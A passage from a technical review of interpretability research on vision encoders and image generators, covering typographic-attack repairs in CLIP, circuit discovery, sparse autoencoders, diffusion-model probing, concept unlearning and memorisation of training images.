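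The similarity to a caption divides in the same way. If t is the caption's representation and c_h is the contribution of component h, the similarity is Σ_h c_h·t, apart from rescaling. Suppose the apple's score for "iPod" exceeds its score for "apple" by 6, with 5 coming from one head, 2 from another and −1 from everything else. The first head is the obvious one to test. Subtracting its contribution would leave a difference of 1, but switching the head off could have a larger or smaller effect. For example, the second head may depend on the first one's output, and then its contribution would disappear too. The decomposition counts only what each head adds directly to the final representation, so it can suggest which heads to test, but we still have to switch them off to measure their full effect.

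Hufe and colleagues used attention to choose which parts of the model to test. They studied five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. To find where in the network written words become readable, they pasted the name of a wrong category onto ImageNet photographs and trained linear probes on the class token at every layer. One set of probes predicted the object and the other predicted the pasted word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the word stayed low at first and rose sharply in the second half of the network, exceeding 99% at the end.

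They then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little or none. For each head, they measured how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on the patches with text. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The probe's accuracy for words began to rise steeply only after these heads.

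Hufe and colleagues switched heads off in order of this score, setting to zero only what each head added to the class token. They left a head off if doing so improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement, or before accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. In the end, they switched off at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

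In every model, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on the images used to choose the heads. Testing on those images favours the method, but accuracy also rose by up to 31 points on other datasets, including photographs of real typographic attacks. On most ordinary datasets, accuracy changed by at most one point. The largest loss was 1.74 points, on a test of recognising aircraft models.

In a second experiment, Hufe and colleagues adjusted the heads instead of switching them off. In these heads, the class token directs a share of its attention to itself, and that share depends on whether the image contains text. They set the share to values from 0 to 1 and rescaled the attention to the image to match. Raising the share weakened the attacks, and lowering it strengthened them. This is better evidence than switching the heads off, because general damage to the model might weaken an attack but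 would be unlikely to strengthen it so regularly.

The repair needs no retraining, but the resulting "dyslexic" models are worse at using text. Hufe and colleagues recommend them where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

### Tracing the connections

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Vi-CD, which searches for connections because a list of heads does not show how information travels between them. The method treats attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes of a graph. A connection from node u to node v represents what u contributes to v's input through the residual stream. To keep the number of connections manageable, all heads in an attention block share one input.

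The search needs pairs of images. Image x contains whatever the circuit should detect, and image x̃ is the same picture without it. The input to component v is then

Σ_u [i_uv r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) r_u(x̃)]

where r_u is the contribution of component u, and i_uv is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The algorithm starts with all connections and tries replacing them one after another with their values for x̃. If the score hardly changes, it leaves the replacement in place. The connections that remain form the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it preserves the model's accuracy on the task when everything outside it has replacement values, so faithfulness is a form of sufficiency.

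The first tests of Vi-CD used ordinary ImageNet classes, with 128 correctly classified photographs for each circuit. An image-editing program produced x̃ by removing the object and filling the gap with plausible background, which avoids the side effects of covering the object with a grey box. In a vision transformer trained with labels, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly all the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. The strongest alternative, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, needed about ten times as many for comparable accuracy. A simpler gradient method did little better than removing connections at random.

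The choice of replacement image limits what these class circuits can show. The replacement has the same background as the original, so connections that carry only background information have nearly the same value in both images, and the search discards them. If a model recognised freight cars partly by the railway tracks, this test would probably not show it.

Two circuits found for the same class with different samples of images also differed, typically sharing 60% to 80% of the connections that appeared in either. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy in the model. The search order may also contribute, because when two connections can do the same job, the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other.

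For typographic attacks, x is the photograph with a misleading word and x̃ is the photograph without it, so the search finds the connections through which the word changes the answer. Żukowska and colleagues then corrected the model without switching these connections off entirely. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs with and without the word, which gave a direction v. Whenever an output h pointed partly along v, they subtracted some of that part:

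h′ = h − α max(0, c)v, where c = h·v / ‖v‖²

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. If h does not point toward v at all, it stays the same.

The test used OpenCLIP and 13 words that had worked in attacks. An attack succeeded if the model chose the written word as its answer. The table gives averages in percent, before and after the correction.

| Added text | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with added text | Attack success |
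|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 57.0 → 55.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 39.1 → 2.8 |
| Many small words | 57.1 → 55.7 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 39.4 → 1.6 |
| Words around the border | 57.1 → 49.9 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 39.5 → 3.1 |

The low success rates in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the researchers reported results at the correction strength that reduced success by 90%. The correction's effect on accuracy is more informative. For the large word, it recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack but lowered accuracy on photographs without text by 1.2 points. For words around the border, it recovered less than half and lowered accuracy on photographs without text by 7.2 points. The choice of words also makes the uncorrected model look more vulnerable than it would be to an arbitrary word. Of the 29 words in the researchers' initial trial, eight fooled the model less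 than 5% of the time when shown as a single large word.

Applying the same correction to an equal number of connections outside the circuit did not have this effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The earlier repair of CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps lacked this control. Correcting only early layers also reduced the attacks. This is compatible with the evidence that readable words reach the class token late, because the patch tokens could carry the word from an early stage, before attention heads transfer it to the class token.

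Żukowska and colleagues also tested circuits for weapons against a manipulation that adds danger-related words to captions so that CLIP matches the wrong images and captions. Each of three circuits cut the measure of successful manipulation from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%, while ordinary retrieval stayed about as good. This shows that a circuit found for one purpose can help with another. Finding these circuits takes a lot of computation because the method must test every connection at least once, and the largest encoders remain a challenge.

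### Encoders trained without text

None of the repairs above involves an encoder trained without text. Goh, Gandelsman, Hufe and their colleagues studied CLIP, and Żukowska and colleagues studied CLIP and a supervised transformer. Training with text matters because written words in images help CLIP match them with captions. According to The Decoder, this is why OpenAI considered typographic attacks a peculiarity of CLIP.

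Ding and colleagues made a direct comparison with DINOv2 when they studied how vision transformers recognise abstract concepts such as "angry". They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 such concepts. Some icons contain only pictures, some contain mainly the written word, and some contain both. They trained transcoders, which approximate each MLP block with sparse features, and traced the features that contributed to each answer. DINOv2 cannot compare images with captions, so one of its two targets was the average representation of other icons for the same concept.

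CLIP processed icons with pictures through features for colours, shapes and objects. The icon for "angry", for example, might depend on features for fire and a face. It processed icons of written words through a different route, from simple visual features to features for text. This text route was much weaker in DINOv2, which fits the truck experiment, where adding a logo hardly affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Such encoders still aren't immune to printed text, since a classifier built on DINOv2 could learn to use a hospital's printed mark as a shape without connecting it to a word.

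Ding and colleagues tested whether these routes matter in CLIP by adding random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At one noise level, disturbing the features that carried half of the measured contribution cut the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh. Disturbing an equal number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. This control may have been too easy, because about 95% of features are inactive for any given image and a random selection consists mostly of those. Equally active features would have been a harder comparison.

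Ding and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was sufficient alone and found that it did no better than a random one of the same size. When they also restored the most active features outside the circuit, the model recovered about 50% of its original score with 3% of these features and 98% with 4%. Restoring the other features did not help when a random set replaced the circuit. They conclude that the circuit is a necessary backbone that needs only a small supplement, but the supplement may not be small. If the percentages refer to all 589,824 features in the model, 4% is about 23,600, compared with an average of 162 in a circuit, and would include most of the features active in a typical image.

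The residual replacement model offers stronger evidence about DINOv2. It uses sparse autoencoders trained at every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised transformer. To find a circuit, the method starts from the score for an ImageNet class and selects the features in the last layer that contribute most to it. It then works backwards, selecting the features in each earlier layer that contribute most to those already chosen. It estimates these contributions with gradients and tests the finished circuit by setting features to their median values. The table shows the results for 1,500 images, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

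| Percentage of the class score | Supervised | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the circuit alone | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Kept by a random circuit alone | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Lost without the circuit | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Lost without a random circuit | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the circuits are sufficient in all three models. The last two show why a test of necessity needs a baseline. A 99.8% drop in the score is not decisive on its own, because removing random features from DINOv2 lowered the score by 90.1%. Replacing so many features at once may take the model outside its normal range, whichever features are replaced. Both measures reflect only the model's final output, so the developers added a third test for the steps in between. They switched off circuit features in one layer and measured how far the circuit's features in later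 layers fell. In DINOv2 these fell by 54.8% on average, compared with 33.9% for random circuits. Since DINOv2 has no ImageNet classes of its own, all these results describe the encoder together with a classifier.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also reports repairing a model, but only the supervised transformer, which associated graffiti with freight cars. For each of seven classes with a known false cue, the researchers examined the circuit for one image and switched off the feature responsible. The model became better at distinguishing images that contained only the cue from images of the real object. Its average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 points. An existing method that analyses every training image in a class reached an AUC of 0.917, so inspecting one image per class achieved most of that method's improvement.

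*From Activation to Intervention* investigates what a DINOv3 feature represents by increasing or decreasing it in the patch tokens and decoding the result into a picture. The researchers add only the change in that feature to the original tokens, so that the autoencoder's reconstruction errors do not affect the picture. The photographs that most strongly activated one feature suggested that it represented a bird's tail in a certain pose or in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which pointed to colour instead.

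One test of whether the edited pictures help had a language model predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. For DINOv3 features on a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 73.0% when the language model saw examples with high and low activations, and 74.8% when it also saw the edited pictures. On ImageNet, adding the edited pictures lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. The benefit was small, but it appeared in seven of the eight combinations of encoder and dataset, some of which used SigLIP 2, an encoder trained with captions.

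The edits did not always work. When the researchers ran the edited pictures through the encoder again, features of the patch tokens had changed in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, and features of the class token 87.0% of the time. The autoencoder or the decoder that generates the pictures could have caused the failures. Even a perfect edit would show only what the feature represents, not whether an application built on DINOv3 relies on it.

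## Examining image and video generators

Researchers needed a separate decoder to turn DINOv3's edited tokens into a picture that showed what a feature represented. A generator makes this easier because it already outputs pictures. If an examiner switches off a feature for trees and the trees disappear, anyone can see the result, and a segmentation program (one that outlines and names objects) can measure it across thousands of pictures.

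Generators are harder to examine than encoders in some ways. An encoder processes a photograph once, but a diffusion model often runs the same network 15 to 50 times to make one picture, and a layer may hold different information each time. A generator also starts from random noise, so the prompt is the only input with a readable meaning, and there is no input photograph on which to draw a heat map.

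### One step of a diffusion model

Most of the research below examines Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models whose parameters anyone can download. It has three parts. A text encoder, which in the first versions comes from CLIP, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a 512-by-512-pixel picture into a 64-by-64 grid, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture. A network called a U-Net removes noise from the latent.

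In training, the program adds random noise ε to the latent z₀ of a real picture, which gives z_t = z₀ + σ_t ε, where σ_t is the amount of noise at time t. (Stable Diffusion also rescales the latent, which these formulas leave out.) The U-Net learns to predict the noise by reducing the loss ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where c stands for the prompt's vectors. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeats four operations until t = 0:

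1. The U-Net takes in the noisy latent, the time and the prompt. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages from 64 × 64 to 8 × 8, and its second half enlarges it again. Skip connections carry results from the first half straight to the second.
2. Along the way, self-attention mixes information between positions in the picture, and cross-attention brings in information from the prompt.
3. The program usually runs the U-Net again with an empty prompt and exaggerates the difference: ε̃ = ε(∅) + w[ε(c) − ε(∅)]. Here ε(c) and ε(∅) are the predictions with and without the prompt, and w is greater than 1.
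4. It estimates the finished latent as ẑ₀ = z_t − σ_t ε̃ and puts back a smaller amount of noise, σ_s ε̃, to get the input for the next step.

An examiner can look at the cross-attention weights, which connect words with positions in the picture, or train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the U-Net's layers, including the 8 × 8 grid in the middle. Because the same layers run at every step, the examiner can also find out when a piece of information first appears. For comparison, decoding ẑ₀ at that step shows how much of the final picture is already visible.

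### Switching units in a GAN

Researchers were editing the internals of generators before diffusion models became common. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied GANs that produce pictures of rooms and churches in a single pass. They treated each channel of a layer as a unit, marked the objects in the pictures with a segmentation program, and matched units to objects using the overlap score from Network Dissection. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables of many colours and shapes, with an overlap of 0.34. In a generator of living rooms, units in the first layer matched almost no objects, many in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, and those from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

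A unit that matches trees may not cause the generator to draw them. To test this, Bau and colleagues switched sets of units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to a constant typical of the object. They measured the average causal effect, E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)], where s is the share of pixels that show the object. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for the units with the largest effect.

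Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser, and windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suspect that the GAN has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as defining the scene. It may also be that more than 20 units produce the chairs, since switching off larger sets of tree units removed more trees.

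Switching units on gave a more surprising result, which depended on location. When the researchers activated the door units at one position on a building, a door appeared there in a size and style that suited the building. The same edit produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The later layers evidently combine the signal with its surroundings, so a strong effect in one context doesn't guarantee any effect in another.

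They also used the method to repair flawed pictures. In about ten minutes of looking at the pictures that activated each unit most, they found 20 units associated with visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. FID compares generated pictures with real photographs, and a lower score means they are more alike. Human raters found the repaired picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons. The test used pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the average picture would improve less.

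### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether Stable Diffusion represents how far away things are, although its training included no depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and discarded offensive, distorted or flat-looking ones, leaving 617. They used two existing programs to label the finished pictures, TRACER to mark the main object and MiDaS to estimate relative depth. They then trained linear probes to predict these maps from the U-Net's self-attention layers, with a separate probe for each layer and step.

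The table compares the U-Net to the VAE and to a U-Net with random parameters. Overlap is the Dice coefficient, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The depth error has no unit because MiDaS gives only relative depth.

| Probed network | Object overlap, step 5 | Object overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
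| VAE | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Random U-Net (best layer) | not reported | 0.30 | not reported | 0.95 |

Every probe used the same training settings, so the results may understate what a probe could read from the random network, as happened with DINOv3. How early the probe worked is more striking than its final scores. It could outline the main object at the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise and TRACER found nothing in it. For one image of a hotel room, the probe recovered the depth layout by step 5, while MiDaS could not recover it from the decoded picture until step 11.

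Chen and colleagues then tested whether the U-Net uses this information. They shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. After edits to the first five steps, the object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. Similar edits to depth in the first three steps gave an error of 0.63 relative to the shifted depth map, compared with 1.02 for the unedited pictures.

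These results are good evidence that the representation affects the picture, although 0.69 is well short of full control. Comparing against the unedited picture shows that the edit had an effect, but comparing against equally large edits in random directions would have been a stronger test.

### Linking words to regions

Cross-attention gives a more direct view of the prompt's influence. At each layer and step, the attention weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where the queries Q come from positions in the picture, the keys K come from the words, and d is the dimension of each query and key. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu et al., 2022) enlarges each word's weights to the size of the picture and adds them up over heads, layers and steps to produce one heat map per word.

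To check the maps, the researchers outlined by hand the objects that the nouns referred to in 100 pictures. For 80 common kinds of object, the maps overlapped with the outlines by 64.8% on average. Marking the whole picture gave 20.4%, and the best program trained on human outlines reached 84.0%. When the researchers swapped nouns between prompts to produce unlikely scenes, the overlap was still 60.8%. On average, raters judged the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives about "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

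Some attention maps pointed to the cause of common errors. Given the prompt "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion tended to draw only one of the animals, and the two words' maps overlapped more when it did. The maps for adjectives extended far beyond the object being described, and changing only the adjective while keeping the layout fixed changed the whole picture.

Like DINO's attention maps, these maps show the weights but not the vectors that the words supply. The text encoder has also already mixed information between words, so the vector for "hat" may partly describe the monkey wearing it. Adding up all the heads hides differences between them. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores heads by how strongly they respond to a given visual concept, so examiners can leave out the less relevant ones. *Attention Dynamics in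 Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the steps separate to show how words compete for the same region over time.

Editing experiments provide evidence that attention affects the layout. The Prompt-to-Prompt method controls the attention maps while changing the words, and the layout of the picture stays largely the same. This would not work if the maps only reflected a layout the network had determined in some other way.

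### Features in SDXL Turbo

Attention maps cover only what the prompt mentions. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that have no matching word. They chose SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that can make a picture in one step, which avoids the complication of multiple timesteps. From 1.5 million prompts, they collected what each of four cross-attention blocks added to the U-Net's running total. Each block's autoencoder had 5,120 features, and the best version used 160 at a time, or about 3%, a much larger share than in the autoencoders for DINOv2 and CLIP.

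To measure the features' effects, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one with a pig and one with a bunny. While the model generated the bunny picture, they inserted the features active on the pig and removed some of the bunny's own. A good edit should bring the picture closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, without changing much else.

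For the same amount of overall change, SAE features produced more of the desired change than single neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit. They also did better than transferring the block's whole output, though that simple method was highly effective too. The main benefit of the features is therefore finer control rather than a stronger effect. When the task was to delete an object, the object often moved elsewhere in the picture instead. The test used only the 296 of 450 candidate pairs in which the relevant object was present and correctly outlined. This makes the comparison cleaner but probably overstates how well all the methods work.

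The blocks seemed to have different roles. One in the second half of the U-Net mattered most for objects and details, and the next one for colour, material and style. An earlier block had a strong effect on composition when the researchers edited pictures by hand, but the test rarely selected its features. The test may have understated this block's role, because pictures generated from the same noise and nearly the same prompt often share a composition.

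The features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the full SDXL model without further training. Adding a feature to both the run with the prompt and the second run with an empty prompt largely cancelled its effect, so Surkov and colleagues added it to the first and subtracted it from the second.

Many newer generators use a transformer instead of a U-Net. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) give Stable Diffusion 3 as an example in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. Surkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on layer 18 of FLUX Schnell, another transformer generator, and found features that visibly changed its pictures. They show examples rather than scores, so their result shows only that the approach can work. The roles of SDXL Turbo's blocks can't carry over directly to these transformers, which lack a U-Net's shrinking and enlarging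 halves.

### When layout and style appear

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the start, middle and end of a 50-step generation process. They named a feature after an object if the feature's active region overlapped that object by more than 50% in generated pictures. They then used these names to predict where each object in a new prompt would appear.

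At the first step, predictions from the middle of the U-Net had an average overlap of 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. Accuracy rose and then levelled off by the middle of the process. That early score is modest, since marking the whole picture scored about 0.20 on Tang and colleagues' images. The comparison is loose because the pictures were different, and a baseline that guessed each object's usual position would help in judging the score. The sampling method in this experiment normally adds no new randomness, so the starting noise and the prompt already determine the final picture, which helps explain why the layout is readable so early.

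The researchers also edited features at different points during image generation. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and they strengthened features for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes across the whole picture.

| Stage | Moving an object | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object appears in the chosen quarter | The composition changes, but the style does not appear |
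| Middle | The layout stays, with some distortion | The style appears and the layout stays |
| Final | Only small details change | Only fine texture changes |

In one middle-stage edit, strengthening "book" in a corner turned a teacup there into a book but left the large book where it was. Chen and colleagues had also found that late edits could not move objects. SDXL Turbo seems to follow a similar progression from composition to style across the layers of a single step.

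The early edits needed to be strong, and Tinaz and colleagues suspect this is because the skip connections and the run with the empty prompt carry the original information around the edit. An edit to a U-Net may therefore have a weak effect because it missed a parallel route, even if the feature is important. They expect diffusion transformers to avoid this leakage and to learn similar concepts, because they believe the training target matters more than the network's design, but they did not test either prediction.

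A feature's effect can depend on the stage of generation, so a safety examiner who switches it off at only one stage may wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

### A model of the scene or a useful statistic

Chen and colleagues present the depth results as evidence that a generator learns more than surface patterns. But the network may only have learned which patterns occur together, for instance that large, sharp objects tend to appear low in a picture and faint, blurred ones higher up. A probe could convert such patterns into depth. Agreement with the MiDaS labels doesn't rule this out, because MiDaS also estimates depth from cues within a single picture, and the probe may have found the same cues.

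The interventions rule out one version of this objection, that the depth information is a by-product which the rest of the network ignores. They don't rule out that the network uses a statistic that correlates with depth, rather than depth itself. MiDaS also measured the depth of the edited pictures, so an edit that only moved the blur and shading could have counted as a success.

If an image generator models the scene, editing one property should also change others that depend on it. When an object is moved back, for example, it should look smaller, nearer objects should hide it, and its shadow should move. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by adding a second object to the depth map and moving it further away in stages. The object receded in the pictures and became blurred in some of them. In one it also became smaller, but the researchers had already shrunk it in the depth map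 to respect perspective, so the size change is weak evidence that Stable Diffusion applies perspective itself.

Stable Diffusion confused chair legs in El Banani and colleagues' matching test. This is evidence against it having a full three-dimensional model of the chair, because a representation that did not depend on viewpoint should have prevented the mistake. Together, the results suggest that Stable Diffusion represents a scene's layout in depth from one viewpoint and uses that layout to generate the image. They show little sign that it represents objects independently of viewpoint.

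Video generators raise the same question about motion and physics. If a ball in a generated video rolls behind a box and comes out the other side at the right moment, the model may have represented the ball's position and speed while it was hidden, or it may have reproduced a common pattern from its training footage. Veo 3's success in mazes doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and researchers outside Google can't inspect its layers because the company has not released the parameters.

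An examiner could adapt Chen and colleagues' design to an open video model. The examiner would train a probe to predict the ball's position in the frames where the box hides it, using an untrained network as the baseline, then change the hidden position and see whether the ball reappeared earlier or later. Video diffusion models usually denoise many frames together, so information can flow from later frames to earlier ones, and the probe might succeed only because the model has already determined where the ball reappears. Editing the ball's speed before it reaches the box would be a better test, particularly in scenes unlike ordinary footage, such as a ball rolling under weak gravity.

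### Removing unwanted concepts

Image generators can produce pornography and imitate artists' styles without their consent. Retraining a model without the relevant images is expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that alter a finished model. Most of them train the model further to avoid a concept. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, argue that this gives little insight into what has changed and often hides the concept instead of removing it. Their method leaves the model's parameters as they are and uses a sparse autoencoder to block the concept while the model is running:

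1. Train the autoencoder on the output of one cross-attention block, with data from all 50 steps.
2. For each step, score every feature by its share of total activation on prompts with the concept, minus its share on prompts without it.
3. Select the features whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. When a selected feature is more active than average, multiply its value by a negative number, so that the feature subtracts the concept instead of merely falling silent.
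5. Pass on everything else unchanged, including what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

A single block can be a good place to intervene even if it is not the only place that holds the information. According to the survey by Lin, Basu and colleagues, earlier work found that styles and copyrighted objects are spread across the layers of the denoising network but are more confined in the text encoder. Later work, however, identified a few cross-attention layers that matter most for style and general facts.

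Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on those styles and objects. Removal succeeds if a classifier no longer recognises the unwanted style or object in the generated pictures. The table gives percentages for SAeUron and for ESD and SalUn, two methods that retrain the model. The ESD and SalUn scores come from the benchmark's developers.

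| | SAeUron | ESD | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style removed | 96.8 | 98.6 | 86.3 |
| Other styles still recognisable | 98.7 | 81.0 | 90.4 |
| Objects still recognisable | 98.1 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Object removed | 84.2 | 92.2 | 86.9 |
| Other objects still recognisable | 90.1 | 55.8 | 96.4 |
| Styles still recognisable | 76.8 | 44.2 | 99.6 |

SAeUron had the best average score of the ten methods for styles and the second best for objects, behind SalUn. Removing an object also left the style unrecognisable in almost a quarter of pictures, so the selected features are less specific than their names suggest. The removal score overstates every method's success, because a picture too distorted to classify also counts as a successful removal.

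The benchmark also suits SAeUron because the autoencoder's 81,600 training prompts covered exactly the styles and objects that it later had to remove. The autoencoder could remove some concepts it had never encountered, but less accurately. A company that wants to block a new kind of harmful picture may therefore have to collect examples and train a new autoencoder.

Whether a removed concept can return depends partly on who controls the model. Cywiński and Deja tested their method, SAeUron, against an attacker who can only write prompts. Their automatic attack searched for five tokens to put in front of the prompt, with 40 rounds of improvement. SAeUron's removal score hardly fell, while the scores of competing methods fell a lot. This is encouraging, but the developers ran the test, and the attack was short. Randomly chosen features also identified objects much better than chance, so the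 features that SAeUron leaves on probably still contain some information about a removed object. An attacker who knows which features SAeUron blocks could look for prompts that use the others.

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) notes that autoencoder methods do not remove the concept from the model's parameters. Anyone who can download the model can run it without the autoencoder, which restores the concept in full. SAeUron therefore works as a filter only when the operator of a service controls the software. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that someone could also use the method to promote harmful content, which would require little more than strengthening the same features.

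That 2026 work and *SAEmnesia* (2025) both train the autoencoder with concept labels to try to separate concepts more cleanly. This could reduce the damage to other content, but it gives up one of the autoencoder's advantages, the ability to reveal features nobody thought to label.

### Training images stored in the model

A generator can also reproduce particular images from its training data. Carlini and colleagues introduced the standard way to demonstrate this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). For Stable Diffusion, they chose captions whose images appeared many times in the training set. They generated many pictures from each caption and looked for nearly identical results, since a caption normally gives varied ones. They then compared those pictures with the training image to confirm that it had been copied.

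They also attacked models that take no prompt and were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), they recovered 1,280 different training images, about one in 40 of the 50,000 in the set. The attack required access to the training set and several models trained on different parts of it. Outsiders rarely have either, so the number is a better measure of how much a model can retain than of how much an outsider could extract.

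According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), extraction succeeds more often for images with more copies in the training data, and removing copies before training reduces memorisation. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that some systems trained on deduplicated data still reproduced what he calls template verbatims, training images that are largely intact apart from certain regions. This is probably because a simple search for duplicates counts the same product photograph in ten colours as ten different images, although most of the pixels are the same.

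A model's attention can help an examiner detect such partial copies and find the copied part of a picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, report that memorised regions attend much more strongly than other regions to the prompt's final token at the last denoising step. This pattern doesn't explain why the model memorised the region, and researchers disagree about the cause. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including overly specific captions, small training sets and individual trigger words, and proposes another, the vectors that the CLIP text encoder supplies.

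*Finding NeMo* (2024) traces memorisation to individual neurons. If a few neurons are responsible for a memorised image, a developer could switch them off without changing the rest of the model, much as Bau and colleagues removed the flaws from their GAN.

*Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes this. It reports that pruning a model's weights to stop memorisation does not remove the memorised images, at least not without harming the model's other pictures. After pruning, the prompt's usual text vectors no longer produce the image, but other vectors spread widely across the text-vector space still do. Different vectors can produce the same training image through quite different activations. Different pruning methods also select inconsistent sets of weights for the same image, which would be strange if the image were stored in one place.

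Both sets of results could be correct if the model needs these neurons to produce the image from a particular prompt, but not from every input. Switching them off would then stop that prompt from working, while other inputs could still produce the image. How dangerous this is depends on what access people have to the model. A vector found by mathematical search may not correspond to any text that a user could type, but someone with the model's parameters can supply the vector directly.

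*Finding DoRI* reports better results from adversarial fine-tuning. This method retrains the model against inputs that still reproduce the image, and it doesn't assume that the image is stored in one location. The pruning results suggest a harder test for SAeUron, which is to search through all possible text vectors instead of five extra tokens. They do not show that SAeUron shares pruning's weakness, since it blocks broad concepts and works differently.

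## Judging whether the explanations can be relied on

An examiner who edits a generator can see the effect in the picture. Claims about encoders often depend on a person or a language model judging that the images that activate a feature have something in common, which is weaker evidence. People easily see a common theme where there is none, so a useful interpretability score has to be high for features that people understand and low for features that mean nothing.

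Some researchers ask people, or a language model in their place, to predict how a feature will respond to new images. Others compare the feature with existing human labels for images. The easiest scores to compute measure properties of the SAE itself, such as how accurately it reconstructs the representation, so they need neither people nor labels.

### Where a feature is active and what it represents

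In May 2026, Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers by asking people about the models' features. Two of the models, ViT-S (small) and the larger ViT-B (Base), were trained with labels. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were all Base size. About 440 people took part online, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

To choose the features, the researchers trained a linear ImageNet classifier on each encoder and took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph, they selected the three SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. Some features were selected for more than one photograph, so the 1,677 selections per model covered between 545 and 1,305 different features.

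Participants saw a synthetic picture that strongly activates the feature, nine photographs that also activate it, and a heat map for each photograph. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The score for a click, called localizability, depends on a heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

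s = 0.5 · p / p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise.

If the average activation is at the 60th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875, and a click at the 30th scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a spot of average activation. Clicks spread evenly over the picture would average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.45 in this example and 0.35 if the average activation is at the 80th percentile. When a feature is active in only a small area, the average is usually at a high percentile, so random clicks score lower. This can't explain the results below, because the models with more concentrated features did better.

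The descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between the descriptions and crops from the nine photographs, as measured by a CLIP model. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives localizability out of 100, and a second column scores the same clicks against heat maps from another method.

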